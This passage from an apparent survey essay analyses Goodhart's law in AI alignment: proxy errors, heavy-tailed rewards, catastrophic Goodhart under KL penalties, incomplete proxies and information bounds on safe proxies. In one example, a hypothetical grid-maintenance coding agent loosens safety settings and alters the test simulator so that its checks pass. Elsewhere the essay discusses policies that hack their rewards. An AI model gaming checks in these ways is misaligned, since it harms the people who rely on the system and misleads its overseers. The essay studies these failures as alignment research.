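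Maximising expected utility under the ideal prior is often very different from maximising the proxy. In one of the team's examples, every action has a normal error, but the standard deviation of the error varies at random between actions and the agent can't see it. A moderately high score is then a good sign. A very high score is more likely to come from an action with an unusually large error, and the expected true utility falls back towards the prior mean. The agent does best with scores not far above zero. The straight-line formula would never recommend this, and it fails here because the errors, taken over all actions, are no longer normal. (When the team varied the shapes of both distributions, the expected true utility stopped growing with the score only where errors had heavy tails and the true values had lighter ones.)

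In another example, called "Goodhart's rollercoaster", the errors cluster around −1, 0 and +1, as they might if the proxy had several distinct faults. Suppose the true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5. A score of 0.4 most likely comes from a true value near 0.4 and an error near 0. A score of 0.6 most likely comes from a true value near −0.4 and an error near +1. Raising the score from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore makes the outcome much worse. Neither score is extreme, so an agent that only avoided the highest scores would not notice this fault.

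In each of these examples, the agent knows the distribution of errors. The team thinks that a real agent would not know this distribution, since priors are hard to specify and the exact calculation may require too much computation. Good actions also tend to lie where designers have little data, which is where the agent has to rely on its prior the most. Once deployed, the agent may have no reliable way to correct its beliefs about values.

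So the agent maximises expected utility under an estimated prior instead of the ideal one. The team observes that this recreates the original problem, with the estimated prior as the proxy. The agent will tend to pick actions for which the estimate is too favourable.

Of the two actions in the earlier example, the one that scored 4 had an error variance of 9 and an expected utility of 0.4, and the one that scored 3 had an error variance of 0.25 and an expected utility of 2.4. If the agent mistakenly puts the first action's error variance at 0.25 as well, it calculates an expected utility of 3.2, picks that action and gets 0.4 on average. An agent with thousands of actions to choose from, and a rough estimate of the error variance for each, will often find one whose variance it has badly underestimated.

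Adding a prior over priors doesn't solve this, because the agent would have to estimate that too. The team expected little benefit from further levels, but they hoped that reasoning with an imperfect prior would leave a smaller gap than maximising the proxy directly. In their illustration, some actions are safe, with true values close to the average, and others are unsafe, with true values that vary widely and bear little relation to their scores. When they gave the agent an estimated prior with the same pattern, the unsafe actions still produced a Goodhart effect. This led them to consider methods that optimise less hard, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the better actions, but they left testing these methods to future work.

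### Averages against worst cases

If the prior can't be trusted, a designer may prefer an agent that assumes the worst. Such an agent scores each policy by the lowest rating any candidate utility function gives it, then chooses the policy with the highest score. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong argues that an agent using a well-constructed average of the candidate functions would probably be safer.

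He divides the variables that might matter into three kinds. The first kind would be good to have more of. The second kind might be necessary, so that variables of the first kind become worthless if any necessary variable falls below zero. The third kind, which might include suffering, would be disastrous if negative. The agent knows how many variables of each kind really matter, but not which ones.

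Suppose there are 100 candidates for a necessary variable and ten of them are necessary. Letting one candidate fall below zero then has a one in ten chance of destroying the value of all the ordinary goods. The averaging agent multiplies that value by 0.9 and accepts the risk only if the ordinary goods rise by more than about 11 per cent. An agent that assumes the worst won't accept the risk for any gain.

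Armstrong uses extreme cases to show the problem with this caution. Even if only one of a trillion trillion candidate variables is necessary, the cautious agent treats each of them as indispensable. If one of them is already below zero, the ordinary goods count for nothing in the worst case, so the agent will give up almost all of those goods for a minuscule chance of bringing that variable back above zero.

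Armstrong argues more generally that any good argument for worst-case choice can be used to improve the prior. Someone who prefers the worst-case rule must believe that the average will go wrong in certain situations. Armstrong asks how bad those situations are and what people would give up to avoid them. The answers are information about the true utility, so the designer can add them to the average and weigh that danger against other gains. Armstrong describes the argument as "not fully proven" and allows that worst-case choice could be safer in practice if people are bad at describing their own preferences.

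The argument also requires designers to state what they fear. In Armstrong's model, a wrong guess about how many variables matter usually does little harm, but omitting a variable or miscategorizing one can be ruinous. A designer who fears an omission but doesn't know what it is has no specific number to include in the average.

A commenter objected that the argument may fail when an opponent decides which variables matter. Suppose a driver must cross a field where an opponent has laid a known number of landmines, some of them duds. The driver can't predict where the mines are, but knows that the opponent wants the vehicle to hit a live one. The commenter thought the driver would need game theory to find the worst arrangement the opponent could choose, and then to pick a path at random with the right probabilities, and that this looks a lot like the worst-case rule.

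Suppose one of two roads is mined, and the mine has a 50 per cent chance of being a dud. A driver who thinks the mine is on the left road with probability 0.6 will always go right and expect an explosion on 20 per cent of trips. An opponent who foresees this will mine the right road, and explosions will occur on 50 per cent of trips. A driver who chooses by tossing a coin faces a 25 per cent chance of an explosion wherever the mine is.

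Armstrong could reply that the driver should have had a better prior, but even a 50–50 prior, which produces the correct figure of 25 per cent, gives the driver no reason to use the coin. Both roads look equally good under that prior, so the driver may go right every time, and a predictable driver is back at 50 per cent. The driver can see value in the coin only with a model of how the opponent responds to the driver's way of choosing. Demski made a similar point in 2019, writing that overcoming the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law seems to require randomisation and that simple Bayesian uncertainty doesn't address that variant. When a reader of *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* asked how the model with 1,005 variables deals with adversarial agents, the reply was "It doesn't, not really."

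## Errors that are rare and very large

An agent can know the average error and its variance and still correct its scores badly, because these don't determine how often extreme errors occur in the tail of the distribution, the part far from the mean. An agent that optimises selects for extreme scores, so the tail strongly influences what it chooses.

### One faulty score in a thousand

Suppose U is normally distributed across actions, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy equals U for 999 actions in 1,000. For the remaining one, the proxy's error is independent of U and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. Nothing about an action shows which kind it is.

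By most standards this is an excellent proxy, with an average error of zero and an average absolute error of only about 0.08. But faulty scores often reach 10, which accurate scores almost never do. The table compares what each score is worth with what the agent would calculate using the shrinkage formula for normal errors if it knew the variance of the errors, which is 10.

| Proxy score V | Chance that the score is accurate | Expected U | Expected U by the normal formula |
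|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% | 3.0 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 97% | 3.9 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 27% | 1.4 | 0.45 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 0.001 | 0.91 |

The formula greatly underestimates what scores of 3 and 4 are worth and greatly overestimates what a score of 10 is worth. An agent that instead knew the average absolute error, and assumed the errors were normally distributed, would estimate their standard deviation at 0.1 and expect a score of 10 to be worth 9.9.

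The agent does worse when it searches over more actions. If it takes the highest-scoring of 100 random actions, it gets a true utility of about 2.4 on average. With 1,000 actions it gets about 2.0, and with 10,000 it gets less than 0.1, because the highest score is then almost certainly a faulty one.

The agent may never have seen such an error. If one action in 1,000 has a faulty score, 37 per cent of random samples of 1,000 actions will contain no faulty scores. A designer who checked 1,000 actions against their true utility could easily conclude that the proxy was perfect.

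### When a KL penalty is enough

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa and colleagues study how the tail of the proxy's error distribution affects a policy trained with a KL penalty, as in RLHF. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. Power laws are a common example, while a normal distribution is light-tailed.

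They find that the penalty works if U and e are independent and light-tailed, U has no upper limit, and V has a continuous distribution. The expected true utility of the best policy then rises without limit as the designer weakens the penalty.

The reason is easiest to see with normal distributions. If β is the weight on the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the base model's probability of each output by a factor proportional to exp(V/β). Since V = U + e, exp(V/β) equals exp(U/β) × exp(e/β). When U and e are independent, the part that depends on e doesn't change the distribution of U, so the policy shifts towards high U just as it would with a perfect proxy. If U and e both have mean 0 and variance 1, the policy's average true utility and average error are both 1/β. Halving β doubles both, so true utility keeps rising even though half of the average score is still error.

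If the base model's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit has an average proxy score above the target. If U is light-tailed and the limit is small, that policy's average U can't be noticeably higher than the base model's, so nearly all of its gain in proxy score is error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. It can happen even if the error and U are not independent.

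To prove it, they construct such a policy. Choose a high score t and raise the total probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t, scaling down everything else slightly to make room. These outputs now add at least t × c/t = c to the average score. The KL cost is at most about (c/t) × log(1/p), where p is the base model's probability of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t increases, while the gain stays at c or more. With an exponential tail, log(1/p) grows in proportion to t and the cost never vanishes. Here are the costs of a gain of at least 10 for two invented base models:

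| Threshold t | New probability of scoring above t | KL cost if p = 1/t³ | KL cost if p = exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The policy in the bottom row behaves like the base model 99,999 times out of 100,000 and otherwise produces an output with an extremely high score. Kwa and colleagues show that the construction also works for language models, where each chosen token (a word fragment) determines the next state and the reward depends only on the finished text.

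The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase the score and the KL divergence together, in which case true utility might still rise. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level, as some versions of RLHF do. Once the average score is large, a policy that occasionally hacks its reward can gain more by making those hacks more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

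A designer can rule out catastrophic Goodhart by capping the reward, but the cap can introduce a new error. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, so clipping a trading agent's rewards would remove its incentive to account for the size of its largest gains and losses.

The problem also arises without a KL penalty. Suppose an agent picks at random among all actions whose score exceeds some threshold. If the errors are independent of the true utility U and have a sufficiently heavier tail than U, raising the threshold eventually brings expected true utility back to its average over all actions, because a very high score nearly always combines an ordinary U with an enormous error.

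These results describe limits, and an agent may do badly long before it reaches one. The errors in the one-in-a-thousand example are light-tailed by this definition, because a normal distribution is light-tailed even with a standard deviation of 100. Expected U eventually starts to rise again, by about one unit for every 10,000 units of V, but it doesn't return to its earlier peak of 3.9 until V reaches roughly 39,000.

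### Useless and harmful optimisation

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines whether the proxy still tracks the true utility among the options with the highest scores. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, the correlation between U and V in this group falls to zero and further optimisation is useless. In the strong form, the correlation turns negative and optimising further does harm. Most of the paper's results assume that U and e are independent.

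In the simplest case, U is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution. An option with U = 0 needs a larger error to pass a high threshold than an option with U = 1, but those that pass exceed the threshold by the same amount on average, whatever their U. Among the options that pass, the score therefore gives no information about U, and expected true utility levels off as the threshold rises.

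When errors follow a power law, options that need a larger error to pass a threshold also exceed that minimum by more on average. Suppose the threshold is V = 10 and the density of the errors falls with the fifth power of their size. An option with U = 1 needs an error of at least 9, and if it passes, its error averages 12, for an average score of 13. An option with U = 0 needs an error of at least 10, and if it passes, its error and score both average 13.3. Among the options that pass, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher, so choosing the top scorers lowers U. In this case, as selection gets stronger, expected U first rises and then falls back to the average of an unselected option, but no lower.

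A high overall correlation between U and V gives little protection against rare, very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, for bounded U and power-law errors, selecting a smaller fraction than the top 14 per cent can be counterproductive even when the correlation is 0.99. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

The results are better if U also has a power-law tail. If the errors have a thinner tail than U, the correlation among top scorers approaches 1. If their tail is thicker, the correlation can still turn negative, but in one of the paper's examples this happens only when the agent selects about one option in four million.

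El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that heavy-tailed errors arise when an algorithm changes the environment it operates in. They simulate a recommender system whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever the system has shown, and a proxy that underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with the true utility. The version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true utility of only 986, while the highest true utility of any version was 56,539. The proxy's errors looked heavy-tailed, though they call the example suggestive and not compelling.

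### Errors that depend on the true utility

Independence is a strong assumption, because an action that exploits a fault in the proxy is unlikely to be average in every other respect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case without independence in which expected true utility falls without limit as the agent optimises V. In this case, the errors have mean zero and the same variance for every value of U. Only the tail varies, and it is thicker for worse options. An agent could therefore know the mean and variance of the error at every level of true utility and still have no warning of the fall.

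Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyze two kinds of dependence between U and e. In one, U and e are jointly normal and U has the larger variance. Expected U then keeps rising with V whatever the covariance between U and e, although the correlation among top scorers goes to zero. They call this case benign. The result depends on U having the larger variance, which is why expected U could fall as V rose in the earlier example, where the error variance was 5 and the covariance was −2.

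In the other case, U is exponential with mean 1, and the errors follow a power law but tend to be larger when U is small. As V rises, expected U falls to zero, the lowest value it can take. If the errors had the same shape but were independent of U, expected U would only return to 1. A thinner tail makes expected U fall faster. If every error is at least 1 and the density of the errors falls with the third power of their size, expected U among actions scoring above 100 is roughly 0.0001. With the fifth power, it is roughly 0.00000001. Very large errors are rarer when the tail is thinner, so when one occurs, it is stronger evidence that U is close to zero.

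Optimizing a proxy can also fail when its errors are light-tailed, if they depend on U. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, U is standard normal, and the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when U lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so the proxy is right on average for every value of U. But extremely high scores come almost entirely from options with U between −1 and 1, so however high the agent pushes V, the expected U of its choice ends up no higher than 1.

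### Measuring the tails of reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models: one from OpenAssistant, built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. The models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat.

Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts looked roughly normal, as did the small model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret because of an outlier. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the chatbot's texts, since nobody would start RLHF from a model that writes random tokens.

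Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chatbot, and the chatbot was almost certain never to write it. A policy that produced this sequence 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and would raise the average score by only about 0.02, whereas catastrophic Goodhart requires enormous gains at a small KL divergence. With the same divergence of 13, a policy could instead restrict itself to the highest-scoring one in 600,000 of the chatbot's own outputs.

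All of these measurements are of the proxy V, but the theorems' conditions for good outcomes concern the tail of the error e. If e is independent of the true utility U, a light-tailed V does imply that large overestimates are light-tailed, because an ordinary value of U can't offset an enormous error. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably aren't independent of U, but they consider it unusual for a heavy-tailed error and a heavy-tailed true utility to combine into a light-tailed proxy.

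El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe how this could happen when the proxy has no long tail but the true utility has a long tail of very bad outcomes. The error is then very large at each of those outcomes. Suppose a reward model scores every answer from 0 to 10 and gives an 8 to an answer whose true utility is −1,000,000. A plot of its scores would show nothing extreme, but the error at that answer is 1,000,008. The limit on the scores does not limit the harm. The same construction as before, applied to −U, shows that a policy can stay extremely close to the base model and still have a very low average true utility.

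If errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, true utility should keep rising with more optimisation, but earlier experiments with small reward models found that optimising too hard lowers it. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and true utility explains this. They also allow that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models, or that the models in the earlier experiments had heavy tails.

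Later work has added little direct measurement. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, say that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they created heavy tails by raising a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping the original signs. They trained a small language model on these scores and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for the true utility. Under a KL penalty, the training score generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the base model, while the stronger model's rating rose and then collapsed. With penalties that penalize large probability ratios more heavily, the rating usually rose and levelled off.

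Raising scores to a power in this way doesn't change their order, so an agent that picked the highest-scoring answer from a fixed set would make the same choice before and after. KL-penalised training is affected because it weighs the size of score gains against divergence. Whether a reward model has a heavy tail therefore depends partly on the scale of its scores, and Kwa and colleagues' finding of light tails applies to the scale they measured.

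*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the tail separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt. It rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and calls a tail heavy if many responses score close to 1. By that definition, the tails ranged from light to heavy. A bounded score can't be heavy-tailed in the sense that catastrophic Goodhart requires, so these estimates don't contradict the earlier ones.

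The same experiments do show that bounded scores are not enough to keep an agent safe. On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where the correct answers are known, Hsu and colleagues had a system generate up to 1,024 answers and keep the highest-scoring one. Accuracy improved at first but typically fell as the number of answers grew further, even though the chosen answers' scores kept rising.

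### Whether a sample can establish a tail

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know the tail of the error, because nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system. They conclude that developers can't tell in advance when further optimisation will become harmful, and so should limit it on principle. They also consider the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default, since the error in a proxy for something as complicated as human preferences can grow in many ways. This second claim is a judgement about what errors are probably like, and it doesn't follow from the first, because an unknown tail could also be harmless.

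Even a designer who could observe true utilities would face a version of this problem. Replacing one error in ten million from any light-tailed distribution with a draw from a heavy-tailed one makes the whole distribution heavy-tailed, so the theorem about easy, unlimited gains applies to it. But a sample of 30,000 errors has at most a 0.3 per cent chance of containing a replacement, and without one it looks exactly like a sample from the original distribution. The same argument applies to larger samples if the replacements are rarer, so no finite sample can establish that a tail is light. Statisticians can fit a curve to the largest values they have seen and extend it, but this assumes that the same pattern continues beyond those values.

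A reward model's error has a maximum, because the model reads texts of limited length and so has a finite number of possible inputs. But Kwa and colleagues point out that there are more than 10^2000 of these inputs, too many to search to find it.

A sample can still put an upper bound on how often large errors occur. If a designer checks 30,000 randomly chosen actions against their true utility and finds no large error, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that such errors affect fewer than about one action in 10,000. This doesn't bound the size of the errors, but it is useful when the agent chooses among few actions. If the agent takes the best of 100 actions drawn in the same way, the chance that any of them has a large error is at most about 1 per cent. If it takes the best of 10,000, that chance could be as high as 63 per cent.

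## A proxy that leaves out something valued

A designer who knows nothing about the distribution of a proxy's errors may still know what causes them. One common cause is that the proxy counts some of the things people value and leaves out others. If all of these things need the same limited time, money or material, an agent may be able to work out which way the error will move.

### Two goods from one pool

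In the comments on *All I know is Goodhart*, Isnasene gave an example in which a person's true utility is U = x + 2y. In every environment the person has known, y was 10 and x varied between 1 and 4, so the person doesn't know that y matters and adopts the proxy V = x. But x and y draw on the same limited resources, so x + y cannot exceed 20.

The person starts at x = 2 and y = 10, where U is 22. The pool has 8 units to spare, so x can rise to 10 without affecting y, and U rises to 30. After that, each extra unit of x adds 1 to U but takes a unit away from y, which subtracts 2. When x reaches 20, y is 0 and U is 20, which is lower than at the start.

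The error here is V − U = −2y, which is never positive because the proxy omits something good and so understates the true utility. Between x = 2 and x = 20, the error rises by 20, from −20 to 0, while the proxy rises by only 18, so the true utility falls by 2. Armstrong's designer could tell the agent that the error grows by more than the proxy. This example adds that it might do so because the omitted good, y, falls as x rises.

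Isnasene's point was that even a detailed knowledge of this structure doesn't tell the agent when to stop. Suppose the agent knows that U is a weighted sum, that the proxy omits exactly one good, and that the two goods share a pool. It still needs the weight on y and the size of the pool:

| Weight on y | Size of pool | U at the start | Best x to stop at | U at that point | U if x takes the whole pool |
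|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 22 | 2 | 22 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | 22 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 22 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 7 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

In the first row the agent shouldn't start at all, and in the last it should never stop. An agent that knew what y was could measure the size of the pool, since that is a fact about the world. But the weight on y is a fact about U, and the agent couldn't infer it even from a complete record of the person's past utility, because y never varied. In that record U = x + 20, which fits both a weight of 2 on y and a weight of 0 with a constant of 20 added.

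The agent can bound the error if the designer supplies a bound on the weight. With a pool of 20, taking everything for x raises the proxy by 18 and the error by 10 times the weight, so it does harm only if the weight is above 1.8. If the designer is sure that the weight is at most 1.5, the error can grow by at most 15. This bound also assumes that y can't fall below 0. If y could fall to −100, the error could grow by 165.

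### When every incomplete proxy fails

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) extend this kind of example to any number of goods, which they call attributes. The true utility U increases with every attribute, while the proxy V depends on only some of them and increases with each of those. Raising any attribute uses up resources, the total is limited, and each attribute has a minimum value. The agent changes the state of the world until V is as high as possible, and the designer knows nothing else about the path it will take.

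If this process settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lower limit. If an omitted attribute were still above its limit, the agent could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes, and so raise V. That would mean V was not yet at its maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a system that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true utility U is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, revenue and quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being start at 7 each, so that U is 16. Optimizing a proxy that counts only revenue and quality can raise U at first, to as much as 20 when all four attributes equal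 5. At the proxy's maximum, revenue and quality are about 7.1 each, the other two are zero, and U has fallen to 14.1. In the paper's own simulation, U eventually fell below its starting value whichever two attributes the proxy included.

Driving the omitted attributes to their limits can be disastrous, and their main theorem gives the conditions under which it is. The first is compactness. For every level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint, ignoring the lower limits, and have U at or above that level must be bounded and include its own boundary. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. The second condition is that some omitted attribute has a low enough lower limit. Given compactness, for any level of utility, however low, there is a limit low enough that maximising the proxy brings U to or below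 that level.

Compactness tends to hold when spending more on an attribute brings diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. Compactness follows if every attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows and some further conditions on the form of U and the constraint are met.

The two-good example doesn't meet the compactness condition, since a unit of resources always buys 1 unit of utility as x and 2 as y. If the goods had no lower limits, an agent with the proxy V = y could lower x and raise y forever, increasing U as it did so. The proxy V = x would still do harm. Compactness is the condition for *every* incomplete proxy to fail, but a particular proxy can fail without it.

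### Ways to stop the decline

The simplest remedy in the model is for the agent to leave the omitted attributes as they are. With y fixed at 10 and a pool of 20, the agent raises x to 10 and stops, with U at 30. The error stays at −20, and it would stay constant whatever weight the person put on y. So if the proxy is right about the attributes it does mention, keeping y constant ensures that the error doesn't grow, even when the agent has no information about how much anyone values y. But the agent has to preserve a set of attributes that is probably large and that nobody has listed for it.

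Alternatively, people can replace the proxy at regular intervals. If the agent might sacrifice a huge amount of some omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, the safest choice is to switch it off at once, which gains nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by assuming that the agent wastes no resources. The designer then builds a proxy from the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivities. Close to the current state, any increase in this proxy also increases U. When the world has moved too far for that to hold, the designer changes the proxy or stops the agent. The agent must therefore change the world slowly enough for people to keep up.

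Combining the two remedies gives the strongest guarantee. At each step, the proxy includes only the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivities, and the agent holds everything else constant. The agent then moves resources from where they do least good to where they do most, and the world converges on the best possible state. The proof assumes compactness. It also assumes that as an attribute increases, each further unit adds no more utility than the last and takes at least as many resources.

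In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of this model, Neth objects that the last two remedies assume away the problem. The designer must be able to measure every attribute, because the next proxy may include any of them. Sensitivities are facts about the true utility, so the designer must measure that too. A designer who could measure both would have little reason to use a proxy.

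Neth prefers a more modest rule, in which people let the agent maximise the best proxy they have, stop it when things start getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether U is rising or falling. In the two-good example, U starts to fall just after x passes 10, so a person who notices can stop the agent there without knowing the weight or the size of the pool. But in practice the damage may show up late or have some other cause, and Neth expects people to find it hard to tell when a proxy is failing.

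### How plausible the key condition is

One reviewer summarized *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), on its NeurIPS page, as saying roughly that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if it can end up in an arbitrarily bad region. Neth shows that this is a drawback, because compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why proxies fail.

It is too weak because the theorem also needs a low enough lower limit, and actual limits may not be that low. In Neth's example, U = x + y, the proxy is x, the resource constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither good can fall below zero, so compactness holds. Maximising the proxy gives y = 0 and x of about 4.25, so U ends at about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each good but a small gain for someone who started with 2 of each. If y could fall to −10, U would end at about −5.7 regardless of the starting point.

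Compactness is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a minimum. If U can't go below zero, every state that the resource constraint allows has U of at least zero, and these states extend without limit in the downward directions. Neth compresses the utility in the same example into the range from 0 to 1 without changing how it ranks states. Compactness then fails, but the proxy still leads to the same corner, where the same people are still worse off.

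Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every state that maximises the true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower limit. Maximising the proxy then reaches none of those states, because it drives all the omitted attributes to their lower limits. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its lower limit now, and every possible state in which that attribute is at its lower limit is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy then leads to a state worse than the present.

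Both conditions hold in the original two-good example. The present is worth 22, and with y at zero, a pool of 20 can provide at most 20. If the pool were 40, Actual Balance would fail, because x = 40 and y = 0 is worth 40, more than the present. Minimal Balance would still hold, since spending the whole pool on y would be worth 80. Optimizing the proxy would then improve on the present by 18 but reach only half of the possible 80.

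Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the world is at least somewhat well-rounded. A university department that maximises its number of publications might gain from making each paper slightly less significant. If it reduced the papers' significance to the minimum, no number of them would make up for the loss.

That judgement is more specific than the warning in Armstrong's post that maximising V ends up worse than the default. A designer can reach the same warning by asking whether anything could compensate for losing one omitted thing. The agent can't check the answer, just as it can't check Armstrong's warning. Neither condition can be used to predict how soon the decline begins, because Neth's results, like the theorem they improve on, concern only where the process ends.

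### How many bits a safe proxy needs

A designer could try to leave less out of the proxy. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a proxy would have to contain before a very capable agent could safely maximise it. They consider proxies that score outcomes and ignore the actions that led to them. The true reward U of an outcome lies between −1 and 1. The designer fixes the proxy V before the agent learns about its environment, and the agent then chooses the policy with the highest expected V.

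One can measure the content of a proxy V by its mutual information with the true utility U, which is the number of bits that knowing one provides about the other. If the designer sends the agent a message of fixed length and the agent builds V from it, the message must have at least that many bits. For example, when developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, each choice supplies at most one bit.

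Two baselines define what counts as a catastrophe. The *contemporary value* is the best expected U from a policy that contains no information about the environment or what the designer wants. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there. The *primordial value* is the expected U when a highly capable agent maximises a reward function that contains no such information, and so reorganises the world to suit an arbitrary goal. Marklund and colleagues assume that the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value well above it. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

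Let t be this threshold. Let b be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward obtained in that case. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment could bring the outcome about, averaged over possible environments, and p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If performance is at least t, then

I(U; V) ≥ (1/p) × [t log(t/b) + (1 − t) log((1 − t)/(1 − b))],

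where I(U; V) is the mutual information and the logarithms are to base 2. The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability t and the other with probability b. If t is 0.5 and b is 0.01, it is about 2.3 bits. The proxy then needs at least 23 bits if p is one in ten, and 2.3 billion bits if p is one in a billion.

The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. The designer therefore needs a list of safe outcomes long enough to include one the agent can reach. If each is attainable with probability p, the agent will go through 1/p of them on average to find one. In the model, knowing that one outcome is good doesn't help the designer judge the next, so the designer has to identify each entry on the list separately.

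Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. The proxy rewards the agent for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the settings that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could fix this fault in the proxy, but not every fault such an agent might find. Here an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome could take terabytes, and that a sufficient list of outcomes might contain millions or billions.

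Those figures probably overstate what the theorem requires. By the paper's own calculation, the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long each one takes to write down. If one outcome in a million is safe, 20 bits are enough. The 2.3 billion bits in the earlier example would fit into less than 300 megabytes. Each entry would need terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

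### What the theorem assumes

The theorem treats the true rewards of different outcomes as independent draws from one distribution. People's values are not independent in this way, since a person who dislikes one blackout will dislike a similar one a minute later. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Rewards are the same within a group and independent between groups. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable group.

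Whether grouping helps depends on how attainability varies within a group. In a deterministic environment where an agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none of them, a group is no easier to reach than a single outcome, and the proxy needs as many bits as before. If a group instead contains 1,000 outcomes, each attainable with probability 1 in 1,000 independently of the others, an agent can reach at least one of them 63 per cent of the time, so 1/p falls from 1,000 to about 1.6. Some groups may almost always be attainable, such as all the futures in which the grid's safety settings stay as they are. With p close to 1, the minimum in the earlier example is 2.3 bits. The theorem then no longer rules out a safe message of 3 bits, but it doesn't show that such a message would be safe.

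The theorem also assumes that finding out what is attainable reveals nothing about what is good. This assumption may be false. People may have come to value things that are usually within reach, which would make the designer's task easier. Or the outcomes that only a very capable agent can reach may be worse than a random outcome, which would make the task harder.

### A weaker agent with the same proxy

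The same model gives a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts from a policy that picks at random among the best uninformed policies. It then maximises λ times the expected proxy reward minus the KL divergence from that starting policy, so a higher λ means stronger optimisation. If there is some chance that the uninformed policies differ in how good they really are, then for any number of bits, however small, there is a proxy with no more than that many bits and some λ above zero at which the agent does better than the contemporary value.

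The proof uses a proxy that is a small multiple of the true reward plus independent random noise, V = ηU + noise. Slightly favoring higher V therefore slightly favors higher U on average. As λ rises from zero, the expected true reward initially grows at a rate of η times the average variance of the true reward among the starting policies.

If the proxy has fewer bits than the earlier theorem requires, and that theorem's assumptions hold, maximising it without restraint is catastrophic. Strong optimisation does worse than weak optimisation because it has a wider range of options, not because of the noise. A weak optimiser chooses among the things ordinary policies do, which are mostly harmless, while a strong one chooses from everything possible. In this model, all but a few of those possibilities are worth almost nothing, and the proxy has too few bits to identify the exceptions.

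The result guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but not that the designer has one. If the designer's errors were larger for worse policies, even slight optimisation could do harm. The result also leaves λ unspecified, so the designer is in the same position as the person in the two-good example, who knows that x should rise for a while but not how far. Besides using a KL penalty, developers can limit optimisation by stopping training early or using quantilizers. Marklund and colleagues point out that such limits also reduce what the agent can achieve. They hope that an agent that keeps learning about its designer's preferences as it acts could avoid this trade-off, but their theorems don't cover that case.

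### What the agent could check for itself

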